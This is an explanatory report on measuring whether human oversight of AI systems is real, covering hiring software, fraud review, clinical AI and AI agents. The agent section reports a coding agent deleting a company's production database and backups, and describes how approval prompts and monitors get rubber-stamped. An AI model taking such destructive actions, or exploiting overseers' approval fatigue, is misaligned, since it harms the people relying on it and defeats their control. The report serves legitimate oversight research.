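Tests like these are harder to set for recruiters, because whether an applicant deserved an interview is partly a matter of opinion, whereas a biopsy can confirm a cancer. A test for recruiters is therefore limited by the judgment of the people who set its answers.

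### When a reviewer falls short

The employer should first see whether the other recruiters missed the same files. If all four overlooked a licence on the second page of a scan, the screen may be showing only the first page. If Keller alone missed it, a test without the software's recommendations can help find the reason. Suppose she recognises 80% of qualified applicants unaided, but only 50% once the software has recommended rejecting them. Then she knows the job but the recommendation is swaying her, so she could practise writing down her own view before seeing it. If she recognises 50% either way, she needs to learn more about what driving jobs require.

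If Keller has a low hit rate but almost no false alarms, she may see the errors but hesitate to object. Clearer instructions from her manager about doubtful files could then help more than a course.

Until Keller passes a test on fresh cases, a second recruiter should reread the rejections she approves, starting with those still in the two-day hold. Buser and colleagues report that baggage screeners who fall below a set score must often retrain and requalify before they return to screening. If Keller stops reviewing, her three colleagues cannot read every file in time, so the employer needs a trained substitute or must delay the letters. A low score shouldn't reduce her pay, because recruiters would then have a strong reason to warn one another about the test files.

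### Whether training reduces automation bias

There is little evidence that training in AI literacy helps overseers catch a system's errors. In the most relevant trial in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course worked through six written cases with advice available from a language model. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those physicians reasoned less accurately than the others, so the course did not fully protect them from bad advice. But because every participant had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse.

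The same review describes an experiment in which physicians received identical wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice misled them about equally in both cases. If people defer to confident advice regardless of who gives it, a course on how AI works may not address the main problem.

Practice on the errors people actually make seems more promising. In October 2021, PERFORMS offered an optional set of cases designed to reduce false alarms, which Chen, James and colleagues (2023) describe in *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening*. The 317 readers who completed it and took the regular tests before and after had significantly lower recall rates afterwards. Other changes during those months may have contributed, and a drop in false alarms doesn't show that readers became better at resisting bad advice.

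Mori and colleagues recommend training with the approved system, and the EDPS recommends exercises based on known failures. The first recommendation is based on 99% agreement in a vote among specialists, not on trials. An employer that follows this advice won't know whether the training worked unless it tests its recruiters on new cases before and after.

### Loss of skill through using AI

An overseer who passes the test may later become less competent because she uses the software every day. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to point out adenomas. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with 648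 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was not randomised over time, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The later group of patients included more men, who have adenomas more often, but that should have raised the detection rate. Zhou points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which could matter a great deal. The drop in detection is a reason for concern but doesn't prove that the AI caused a loss of skill.

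Later studies have not found the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
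|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results after using the AI differed significantly from their results before. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had help, but almost none of that gain remained after adjustment for differences between patients. They had apparently learned little from working with the AI. Some of them performed few examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest change in either direction.

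*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a three-year study of 53 doctors. In examinations without AI, those who had been good at finding adenomas continued to improve, while the weaker ones showed no significant change. But doctors tend to improve with practice over three years, which could hide some loss of skill.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss may therefore fade once people work unaided again. Nobody has tested this directly, and it would only partly reassure Keller's employer, because when she halts the software she has to read applications by hand that same day, which puts her in the same position as the Polish doctors.

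The EDPS recommends testing operators periodically without the system. The employer could test its recruiters this way every six months, and have each of them read some applications every week with the system's recommendation hidden.

### The competence file

The employer needs to keep this evidence together, beginning with the skills that each role requires. The EDPS recommends an up-to-date competency matrix for each role that deals with a critical system. For the screening software, it might look like this:

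| Skill | Overseer | Owner | HR director | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging applications against the criteria | Seeded cases | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Knowing the software's limits and failures | Knowledge test and seeded cases | Knowledge test | Yearly briefing | Short briefing |
| Resisting automation bias | Tests with and without recommendations | Briefing | Yearly briefing | Not needed |
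| Pausing, halting and reporting | Drill | Drill | Drill | Knows whom to tell |

Each overseer then has a file. Keller's might contain these invented entries:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Role and scope | Overseer for driving and warehouse jobs |
| System version covered | 4.2 |
| Planted errors caught | 74 of 92, or 80% (95% interval 71% to 88%) |
| Correct rejections overturned | 9 of 92, or 10% |
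| Test without recommendations | 50 of 60 applications judged correctly |
| Stop drill | Paused the test version 25 minutes after reading the alert |
| Earlier attempts | None |
| Valid until | 5 July 2027 |
| Retest sooner if | The software, its screen or the job criteria change substantially; she takes on other jobs; she is away for three months; a check finds a cluster of errors she missed |

Keller clearly meets the 70% minimum, because even the bottom of her interval is above it. The teaching experts who caught 44% of planted errors would have fallen far short. If all of an employer's recruiters fail, its plan for oversight doesn't work, and lowering the minimum would not fix it.

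Like the designation record, the file applies to one version of the software. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) lists updates, new data sources and changed workflows as possible reasons to train people again. A full retest after every minor update would be impractical, so the owner could run each new version on the same 500 old applications and compare its recommendations with the previous version's. If the recommendations hardly differ, a short note to the recruiters is enough. If the new version rejects different people, Keller needs a new test that includes that version's errors.

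The six-month expiry date is a judgement, because nobody has established how fast an overseer's competence fades. In Poland, the decline appeared within three months, so a year without any test would be hard to defend.

### Paperwork and small employers

Proof of competence can become a formality. Once an authority or a customer asks for a file, an employer has a reason to produce one as cheaply as possible, using easy test cases that everyone passes. The file then protects the employer when an applicant complains, but the recruiters are no more competent than before. DLA Piper similarly considers oversight in general fragile when it amounts to "a checkbox" in an impact assessment.

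This objection is strong against files full of certificates, but weaker against files that contain the test cases and raw counts. An outsider can read 20 planted errors and judge whether they are too easy, or ask how many recruiters have failed. An employer could still coach its staff on the answers, so someone other than the recruiters' manager should choose the cases and replace them regularly.

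Cost is a more serious difficulty for small employers. A test with 92 planted errors and 92 correct rejections takes each recruiter about 18 hours. At the earlier rate of €4 for six minutes, that is roughly €740 per recruiter, not counting the cost of writing the cases. A company with 20 applications a week would need about nine weeks to receive 184 real ones.

Sharing the tests would help. PERFORMS gives hundreds of readers the same cases, and a trade association could do the same for users of a common screening product. The software company could also supply test cases, though it would have some incentive to make its errors look easy to catch. A small employer could add a few cases of its own and build up results over a year or two, accepting a wide margin of error in the meantime. If that is too much work, it can read its 20 applications without the software, which takes two hours a week.

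## Checking whether the oversight is real

Maria Keller's test result shows that she can catch most planted errors when she has about six minutes for each file. To find out what she does in a busy week, with a manager who wants the vacancies filled, an auditor, a regulator or a senior manager has to examine her everyday work. Several organisations have confidently described their human review and then been unable to show that it made much difference.

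### Uber's fraud reviewers

Four Uber drivers took the company to court in Amsterdam after it closed their accounts for alleged fraud. They claimed that software had made the decisions without meaningful human involvement and that they had no chance to respond. Uber replied that its software only flagged suspicious activity. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that, according to the company, a specialised team then investigated, and two of its members had to agree before Uber closed an account. In 2021 the district court accepted this explanation and ruled that there had been meaningful human intervention.

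On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided otherwise for three of the four drivers. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, Uber had not shown that its staff's investigations were "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures showing that the team had spoken to blocked drivers before deciding whether to close their accounts permanently. The trade news site TaxiPoint adds that Uber had not made its reviewers' qualifications clear. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver first. According to *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, the interview made it plausible to the court that a human had really intervened.

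Uber lost in the appeal court because it could not show what its reviewers had contributed. The court did not establish that the reviewers never opened a file, or that the drivers were innocent of fraud. Both courts heard about the same two-person procedure, but only the appeal court required evidence that it had made a difference. An employer that can produce only its written review procedure would be in the same position.

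In a separate case, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million in August 2026. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French authority that cooperated on the case, the Dutch authority found no human intervention when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud, or when it suspended or removed them for low ratings. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber plans to appeal and says its policies include human reviews.

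### Polish clerks and Cigna's doctors

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort job seekers into three profiles. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, the software scored each piece of information about a person from 0 to 8 and added up the scores to choose a profile. The German internet research institute HIIG reports that 2% of unemployed people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

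In Poland, clerks could override the software that profiled unemployed people, but early statistics cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* indicate that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. Most lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and they also feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned their decision. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska point out in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the unemployed could not correct the clerks' mistakes either, because profiling deprived them of a right of appeal.

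These figures show that clerks rarely disagreed with the software, but not how often they should have, because an override rate doesn't measure how many profiles were wrong.

A lawsuit filed in California in July 2023 alleges that software at the American health insurer Cigna picked out claims to refuse, and that the company's doctors signed the refusals without opening patients' files. According to the complaint, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, which would come to about 100 hours of work. Cigna has disputed this description of its process, and the figures are allegations, not court findings.

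### What the ICO found among employers

The most relevant evidence for Keller's employer comes from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator. For its *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, more than 30 employers described their use of automated hiring tools between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions.

Most of these employers believed their tools only supported human decisions. According to the *Meaningful human involvement* section of the ICO's findings, they generally required hiring managers to look at applicants' scores on a dashboard and choose by hand who went through. But the employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of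 low-scoring applicants.

In one case study, a tool marks each job applicant red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO regards the red rejections as solely automated. The applicants who most need human review are therefore the least likely to get it. An auditor who watched the manager for an hour might see only careful reading, because the manager would be reading the green files.

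The ICO also rejects the defence that people helped to design and configure the scoring. That work happens before anyone applies, so it cannot change the result for a particular applicant.

The findings come from employers that volunteered, not from an audit or investigation by the ICO. The ICO's *Key findings* says the work covered how employers organise hiring, not outcomes, so it cannot show how many qualified people lost a chance. Employers that agree to talk to a regulator may also be more careful than average, in which case practice elsewhere could be worse.

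Organisations' own accounts are much more reassuring. In government research cited in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and only 2% reported no oversight. That research covers many uses besides hiring, so it doesn't strictly contradict the ICO's findings about employers. But those employers also thought they were checking, so survey answers are poor evidence that organisations actually check.

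### Three questions about a control

According to an August 2026 commentary on the legal website Mondaq, people use "control" to mean three different things: a statement of what should happen, the mechanism that makes it happen, and the record showing that it happened. Even a complete record can document a process that achieves nothing. An auditor should therefore ask whether the employer has stated the control, whether it operates, and whether evidence shows it worked.

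Keller's designation record documents the control. Logs showing that she opened the files and that her overrides stopped the letters would be evidence that the control operates. To show that it worked, the employer needs to know how many of the 45 wrong rejections she and her colleagues caught.

Uber could describe its control but could not show that it operated. Many employers in the ICO's study would have trouble with all three questions. Some had not completed a full data protection impact assessment, which should set out the risks and safeguards. Their managers skipped low-scoring applicants, and many had not checked whether their results were biased.

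The Mondaq commentary breaks an operating control into eight elements: trigger, actor, information, authority, timing, evidence, response and feedback. An auditor can use them to trace a single case, such as a driver whom the software recommended rejecting last Tuesday. The auditor finds out what brought the file to Keller, what she could see on her screen, whether she could have changed the result, and whether she read the file before the letter went out. If she reported a misread licence, the auditor also finds out who dealt with it and whether the software company was told. Tracing five or ten cases takes a day and often reveals a failure that no policy document would show.

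A regulator with little time could ask for ten recent cases in which human review changed the outcome, along with the letters the applicants received. An employer whose recruiters make a hundred overrides a week could supply these within an hour. If the employer can't find ten, or the letters don't match the decisions, the regulator has good reason to look further.

Crick quotes a more demanding standard, set in September 2026 by the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach a view that isn't simply a product of the system's output. Logs of opened files cannot show this, because a recruiter can read every page and still be looking for reasons to agree.

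### Between a checklist and an experiment

The simplest way to check oversight internally is with a checklist. The EDPS published one in May 2026 for the EU's own institutions, with about 40 items in two sections. The first section covers any system whose decisions or recommendations may affect individuals. The second applies when operators supervise a system and have the authority to intervene.

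The EDPS checklist includes measures such as workload limits and the right to stop the system, and also covers how an organisation can find out whether its oversight works. The EDPS suggests that the organisation define performance indicators for oversight, report them to management, record how often operators disagree with one another, and commission an independent audit of both the operators and the software. The organisation should also reconsider its oversight procedure whenever it updates the system.

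The EDPS describes the checklist as a self-assessment tool and says it did not design it as a formal compliance test. That caution is sensible. If Keller clicked "approve" 900 times in an hour, her employer could still tick the boxes for training, documented tasks, accessible override buttons and recorded overrides. The employer could also tick the box for performance indicators by defining the two the EDPS gives as examples, error detection rate and override frequency, without ever looking at the results.

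*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) places compliance tests on a continuum from checklists to experiments. At the checklist end, an auditor confirms that the overseer has had training, has heard about automation bias and has a stop button. This takes few resources and is easy to repeat, but the auditor may assume that the oversight is effective without testing it. A checklist can also grow indefinitely, because there is always another detail of the job to add.

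In an experimental check, overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice and correct faulty outputs. Researchers can also compare two designs to see which helps overseers more. Such experiments produce direct evidence, but they need people who know how to run them, and results from a hospital may not apply to a hiring department. It is also unclear how often an organisation should repeat the experiment as its software and staff change.

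Langer and colleagues call for a middle ground without specifying one. They suggest, for instance, running an experiment when a checklist does not give a clear enough result. This would miss the worst cases, because oversight that exists only on paper can clearly pass a checklist. The potential harm to affected people and the lack of figures on how many errors the overseers catch would be better reasons for testing.

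Their warning about the lack of testable standards is more convincing. Without such standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could afterwards justify whatever it did as the best possible option. The employer can prevent some of this by writing down, before the check, what result would count as a failure.

An experiment may also take less work than the term suggests. Suppose the employer wants to know whether recruiters catch more errors if they write down their own view before seeing the recommendation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 40% to 55%, it would need about 170 planted errors under each arrangement. Adding the same number of correct rejections brings the total to roughly 690 files, or 69 hours of reading, plus the time to prepare the cases. That is feasible for an employer that spends 90 hours a week on review,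 but not for one that receives 20 applications.

### What the override rate can show

Most employers will start with the override rate because their software already records it. Suppose Keller and her colleagues catch 40% of the 45 wrong rejections and wrongly overturn 10% of the 855 correct ones. They make about 18 justified overrides and 86 unjustified ones, so they override about 11.5% of the 900 rejections.

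Another team that overturned 11.5% of the rejections at random, without reading any files, would have the same override rate but catch only about five of the 45 errors.

| | Recruiters who read the files | Recruiters who choose at random |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| Wrong rejections caught | 18 of 45 | About 5 of 45 |
| Correct rejections overturned | 85 or 86 of 855 | About 98 of 855 |
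| Hit rate | 40% | 11.5% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 11.5% |
| *d*′ | 1.0 | 0 |
| *c* | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The last two rows separate two things that the override rate mixes together. The measure *d*′, already used to score individual recruiters, shows how well reviewers tell wrong recommendations from right ones, and zero means that they do no better than chance. The measure *c*, called the criterion, shows how readily they object:

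*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

with *z* as in the formula for *d*′. If *c* is zero, reviewers are as likely to miss an error as to reject a correct output. A positive value means that they lean towards accepting, and a negative value means that they lean towards rejecting. Both teams lean towards accepting, but only the first can tell the files apart.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses an experiment with language models as the overseers to show why the criterion matters. Five models judged restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error, and always had access to the evidence that exposed the error. They caught at least 99% of the errors on average. But some models rejected correct recommendations more often when these came with a longer account of how carefully someone had supposedly checked them. The false-alarm rate of the most susceptible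 model rose from 58% to 96%, while the two most advanced models hardly changed.

An employer might use a language model as a low-cost way to audit its recruiters' decisions. It would need to measure how often the model flags sound decisions as well as how often it catches bad ones, because a model that rejects nearly everything will catch nearly every error. The employer should also check whether the model's verdict changes when a recruiter gives longer written reasons.

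The override rate alone is a poor measure of how many errors reviewers catch. With an override rate of 11.5%, the recruiters could have caught all 45 errors, or none if every override was a mistake.

A very low override rate is more informative. Reviewers cannot catch more errors than they make overrides, so

hit rate ≤ override rate / error rate

An auditor needs at least a rough estimate of the software's error rate before criticising a low override rate. If the software is wrong in 5% of cases and recruiters override 1%, they catch at most a fifth of the errors. If 5% of the Polish profiles were wrong, the clerks corrected fewer than a fifth of them, but if only 0.5% were wrong, the clerks could have corrected them all.

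Another way to distinguish the two teams in the table is to have a second recruiter reread the week's 103 or 104 overrides, which takes only about ten hours. About 17% of the overrides will prove justified if the team reads the files, compared with about 5% if it chooses at random, which is the share of errors among all the rejections. A team choosing at random would rarely get more than ten right in a week, so 18 justified overrides are good evidence that the recruiters are reading the files. The check doesn't measure how many errors they missed, because those files are among the roughly 800 rejections they approved.

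Managers should not set a target for the override rate. A recruiter short of time who must override the system on 10% of files can meet the target by picking files at random, and the monthly report will look the same as if she had read them.

### How large an audit has to be

To find out what recruiters miss, someone has to reread rejections the recruiters approved. If the employer follows the EDPS's example of a 10% sample, a second recruiter reads 90 of the week's 900 files, which takes nine hours. The sample will contain only four or five wrong rejections.

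That is far too few to estimate a hit rate. If there are four and the recruiters catch two, the measured hit rate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 93%. The manager who receives this figure every Monday will see it jump from 25% to 75% and back even when nothing has changed.

As in the test of individuals, a margin of plus or minus 10 percentage points requires roughly 92 errors. The sample yields four or five a week, so collecting them takes about 20 weeks and 184 hours of rereading. The resulting estimate applies only to the team as a whole. Each of the four recruiters accounts for only about one error a week in the sample, so an equally precise estimate for Keller alone would take more than a year and a half.

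Twenty weeks is just within the six months that the AI Act will require deployers to keep logs. An employer that starts its audit late and deletes logs as soon as the Act allows could lose the first files before it has enough errors to count. It should keep the audited cases longer if data protection law permits.

The employer can get a result sooner by sampling the two kinds of decision separately. If the second recruiter reads all the overrides and 90 of the approved rejections each week, the employer will have an estimate with the same margin of error after about nine weeks. The weekly reading more than doubles, to 19 hours, but the total reading time is slightly lower. The employer must then give each approval about nine times the weight of each override, because the recruiter read every override but only about one in nine approvals.

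An audit can count only the errors that the second recruiter recognises. Suppose she agrees with all 18 justified overrides but recognises only half of the 27 errors that her colleagues missed, perhaps because the same unusual career paths puzzle everyone. The measured hit rate will then be 18 out of 31 or 32 errors, about 57%, when the true rate is 40%. She should not see what the first recruiter decided. She should also read some of the 300 applications that the software did not recommend rejecting, mixed in with the others, because otherwise she will know that the software recommended rejecting every application she reads.

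An audit also depends on what the logs contain. Mondaq's commentary notes that an approval record may show that someone approved, but not what information they had or why they agreed. For each application, the employer should be able to find the software version, the recommendation, the documents the recruiter opened and when, her decision and any reasons, and the letter sent. Keeping these logs also means monitoring the recruiters, so they should know what the employer records and who can see it.

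The last item allows the easiest useful check, which is to compare the list of overrides with the list of rejection letters. This takes a few minutes. Any applicant on both lists received a rejection that a recruiter had already overturned.

Together these checks provide much of the middle ground between checklists and experiments:

| Check | Time for the employer | What it can show | What it cannot show |
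|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | About a day | Missing roles, training or controls | Whether anyone uses them |
| Comparing overrides with letters | Minutes | Whether overrides take effect | Whether they are right |
| Rereading a week's overrides | 10 hours | Whether recruiters do better than chance | How many errors they miss |
| Rereading 10% of files for 20 weeks | 184 hours | The team's hit rate, within 10 points | Individual performance, or errors that everyone misses |
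| Experiment with two arrangements | 69 hours, plus preparation | Which arrangement catches more planted errors | Whether the result holds for real files |

An employer that has never checked its oversight should start by checking the letters and the overrides. If these show that the recruiters are choosing at random, or that their decisions don't reach the mailing software, there is no point in spending 20 weeks measuring a precise hit rate.

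### Review times, disagreement and appeals

Other signs of nominal oversight come from records the employer already has. An auditor can use them to decide where to look, but they don't measure how many errors the recruiters catch.

An extremely short review time is the most persuasive sign that oversight isn't real. Nobody can read a CV in four seconds, so a recruiter who approves most files at that speed is not reviewing them. An average can hide this pattern. A recruiter who spends ten minutes on each of 100 promising files and four seconds on each of the other 800 has an average of 70 seconds, which seems fast but possible. The auditor should ask how many files took less than, say, 30 seconds. Some of those quick decisions may be legitimate, such as rejecting an applicant for a driving job who states that they have no licence.

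A long review time is weak evidence of a careful review, because a recruiter can open a file and leave it unread. She has a reason to do this if she knows her manager monitors review times. Averages can also mislead when people approve cases in batches, because the software may divide the time for one click among hundreds of files. This is one reason to be careful with figures like the 1.2-second average in the Cigna complaint.

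Comparing override rates by time of day can reveal fading attention. For each hour of the five-hour daily shift, the four recruiters together review about 180 files a week and would normally override the software on about 21. If they override 21 in the first hour and 8 in the last, week after week, they are probably reading less carefully by the end. But if the software puts the most doubtful files at the top of the list, there will be fewer errors to find later in the day, so the employer should give out files in random order before it draws a conclusion. Recruiters could also hide the pattern by saving some of their overrides for the afternoon.

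Disagreement between recruiters is harder to interpret. If two of them independently read the same 50 files and agree on every one, they may both be right or both be following the software. Frequent disagreement may mean one is careless or the hiring criteria are vague. The EDPS recommends a formal procedure for resolving disagreements on high-stakes decisions. A record of how each was settled would help show which explanation applies.

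Counting reversals on appeal prevents the employer from choosing easy cases, because the affected person starts the check. But few rejected applicants complain, and those who do are unlikely to be typical. If two complain and both turn out to have been qualified, the reversal rate is 100%, but that is not a reliable guide to the other rejections. A low number of reversals is even less informative. In Poland, the unemployed had no right of appeal, so an absence of reversals would not have shown that the clerks were doing well. An employer can also keep the number down by hiding the complaints form or by letting the original recruiter judge the complaint.

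Recruiters who know that the auditor is coming in the second week of March will probably read more carefully that week. The auditor should therefore choose past weeks at random and compare their review times with those from the week of the visit. If review times double during the visit, the auditor should judge the oversight by the ordinary weeks.

### What to do when the check fails

Suppose the 20-week audit finds a hit rate of 40%, and the employer had decided beforehand that it needed 70%. The recruiters have been missing about 27 qualified applicants a week, or 540 since the audit began, and improving the review now would not help those people.

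Rereading every approved rejection from those 20 weeks would take nearly 1,600 hours, which few employers would accept. The audit should narrow the search. If half of the missed errors involve badly scanned CVs, the employer can start with rejected applicants whose CVs were scanned. Applicants for jobs that are still open should come first, because the employer can still offer them an interview. In the meantime, the employer should hold new rejection letters until a second recruiter has read the files, or pause the screening if there aren't enough recruiters.

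The employer then has to find the cause. The EDPS recommends a root-cause analysis after failures and says failures should lead to systemic reviews rather than scapegoating. If recruiters rarely opened the files, the employer should look at their workload and targets before blaming them. If they read the files but did no better than chance, they may lack information or know too little about the jobs. If they overturned the right decisions and the letters went out anyway, the fault is in the mailing software or the way the employer connected it.

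After making a change, the employer should repeat the check that failed, because a new policy or another training day is no evidence that the hit rate has risen. The employer doesn't have to wait another 20 weeks, because it can use planted errors to get a quick answer while the audit of real files continues.

Sometimes the employer lacks the resources to properly review every file. The ICO expects British employers in that position to treat the decisions as solely automated and provide the legal safeguards, including human review for anyone who asks.

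## Overseeing AI agents that take many actions

The screening software makes one recommendation per applicant, which a recruiter can accept or overturn. Suppose the employer replaces the software with an AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out a task through a series of actions, with little step-by-step instruction. The agent opens each application, looks up licences in an official register, emails applicants about missing documents and updates their records. It then books an interview or sends a rejection.

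If the agent takes eight actions per application, 1,200 applications a week produce 9,600 actions. Spending a minute on each would take 160 hours, but the four recruiters have 100 between them.

Even an overseer who reads every action might miss the harm. Suppose the agent cannot find a driver's foreign licence in the register. It emails the driver for a copy, sets a two-day deadline, records that no reply came and sends a rejection. Each step looks reasonable, but a qualified driver who was travelling that week has lost an interview, and the same will happen to other drivers with foreign licences.

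Some actions are also impossible to undo. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that in April 2026 a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, with a single command.

At the end of the week, the recruiter Maria Keller receives a shortlist and a reason for each rejection. She can't tell from the reason "No valid licence" alone whether the driver has no licence or the agent searched the wrong register.

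### How people answer approval requests

A common safeguard is to make the agent ask permission before certain actions. If the recruitment agent asks permission for roughly one action in ten, it makes about 200 requests a day. Answering them takes 33 minutes at 10 seconds each, but checking them properly, at a minute each, takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. That would leave Keller time to review only 16 files in her five-hour reviewing shift.

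People who face this many requests tend to stop paying attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. The best figures come from coding agents, which write and run software. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from earlier that year, gave a figure of 93%. A quarter of interactive sessions now start with the requests switched off.

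Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a summary of Anthropic's research, reports that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%. But they interrupt more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026). Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in.

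A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests may be harmless. Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

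The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an automated monitor. But low stakes alone don't explain the decline within a session, because they were equally low at the start. If Keller's 200 requests arrived in one session, three-quarters of them would come after the fiftieth.

The wording of approval requests makes the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review had contributed to 105 of 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of the 105, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the request was uninformative, usually because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine even though the script can contain anything.

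Frequent approval is also a poor sign of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that frequent approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. An employer that lets the agent stop asking Keller about actions she has approved many times may be removing checks she had become too tired to make.

### An experiment with 36 programmers

People might do better if they checked the finished work instead of each step. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 36 people who had at least basic knowledge of the programming language Python. In each of six short tasks, split into two rounds of three, participants had a coding agent write a function. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They also had to run automatic checks, which the instructions said covered only basic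 functionality.

In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with an obvious fault that failed the checks, and one with a silent fault that passed them. The researchers then measured three things:

- *Perceived oversight* was how confident participants were in the result and how thoroughly they thought they had checked it, each on a scale of 1 to 5.
- *Behavioural oversight* was what they did to check it, such as reading code, running tests or returning to the requirements.
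- *Effective oversight* was whether they found and fixed the planted fault.

Participants fixed the silent fault in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| What the participant did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
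| Fixed it by this route | 26 |

They fixed the other two without a targeted test. In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced the evidence that would have exposed the fault, although most had done some extra checking. In five, they had the evidence on screen but misread it, and in the last four they saw the fault but didn't manage to fix it.

Additional checks do not always provide evidence that an agent's code is correct. In one billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the error, and neither did asking the agent to "check" its code. Entering a charge and an equal refund did, because the balance should have been zero but was not.

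Participants' confidence was almost no help in telling good checks from bad ones. They rated it 4 or 5 in 79% of the failures. Their ratings of thoroughness were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Time spent was a better sign. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the faults they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. Successful participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements were not reliable signs.

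Skill at the underlying task seemed to matter more than familiarity with agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Performance improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their results. More of their checks addressed the right risk, although they didn't check more often. An obvious fault also seemed to make people briefly more alert. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. That last figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence.

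The tasks were short and artificial, and some participants said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. The faults also varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%, so the overall 39% depends on which faults the researchers chose. The distinction between checking evidence and producing it is likely to hold more widely. Keller could spend an hour reading the agent's reasons for its rejections without learning that it searches the wrong register. She would find out faster by giving it a test application with a valid foreign licence.

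### How overseeing agents may weaken the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the way companies now build and use agents wears down the abilities that oversight needs. Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. An agent's user has to get their own work done while also judging whether the agent's steps are correct and safe. The plans, tool calls and explanations arrive faster than anyone can review them.
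2. People respond with shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation or code that passes its tests.
3. Because the agent does the work, they get less practice and lose track of the situation, so they are least prepared to step in when something unusual happens.
4. If developers then train agents on users' approvals, a tired person's approval counts as a success. Training can come to favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which discourage careful review even more.

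The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the third step an irony of automation in 1983. The evidence for this step is the most mixed. The colonoscopy studies had conflicting results on whether doctors lose skill, and in the experiment with programmers, people who often used agents caught about as many faults as those who didn't. With 36 participants, that experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The first two steps have better support, including the decline in Anthropic's planted-request test. The fourth is a prediction, which Mitchell and colleagues present as a possible feedback loop, not a measured one.

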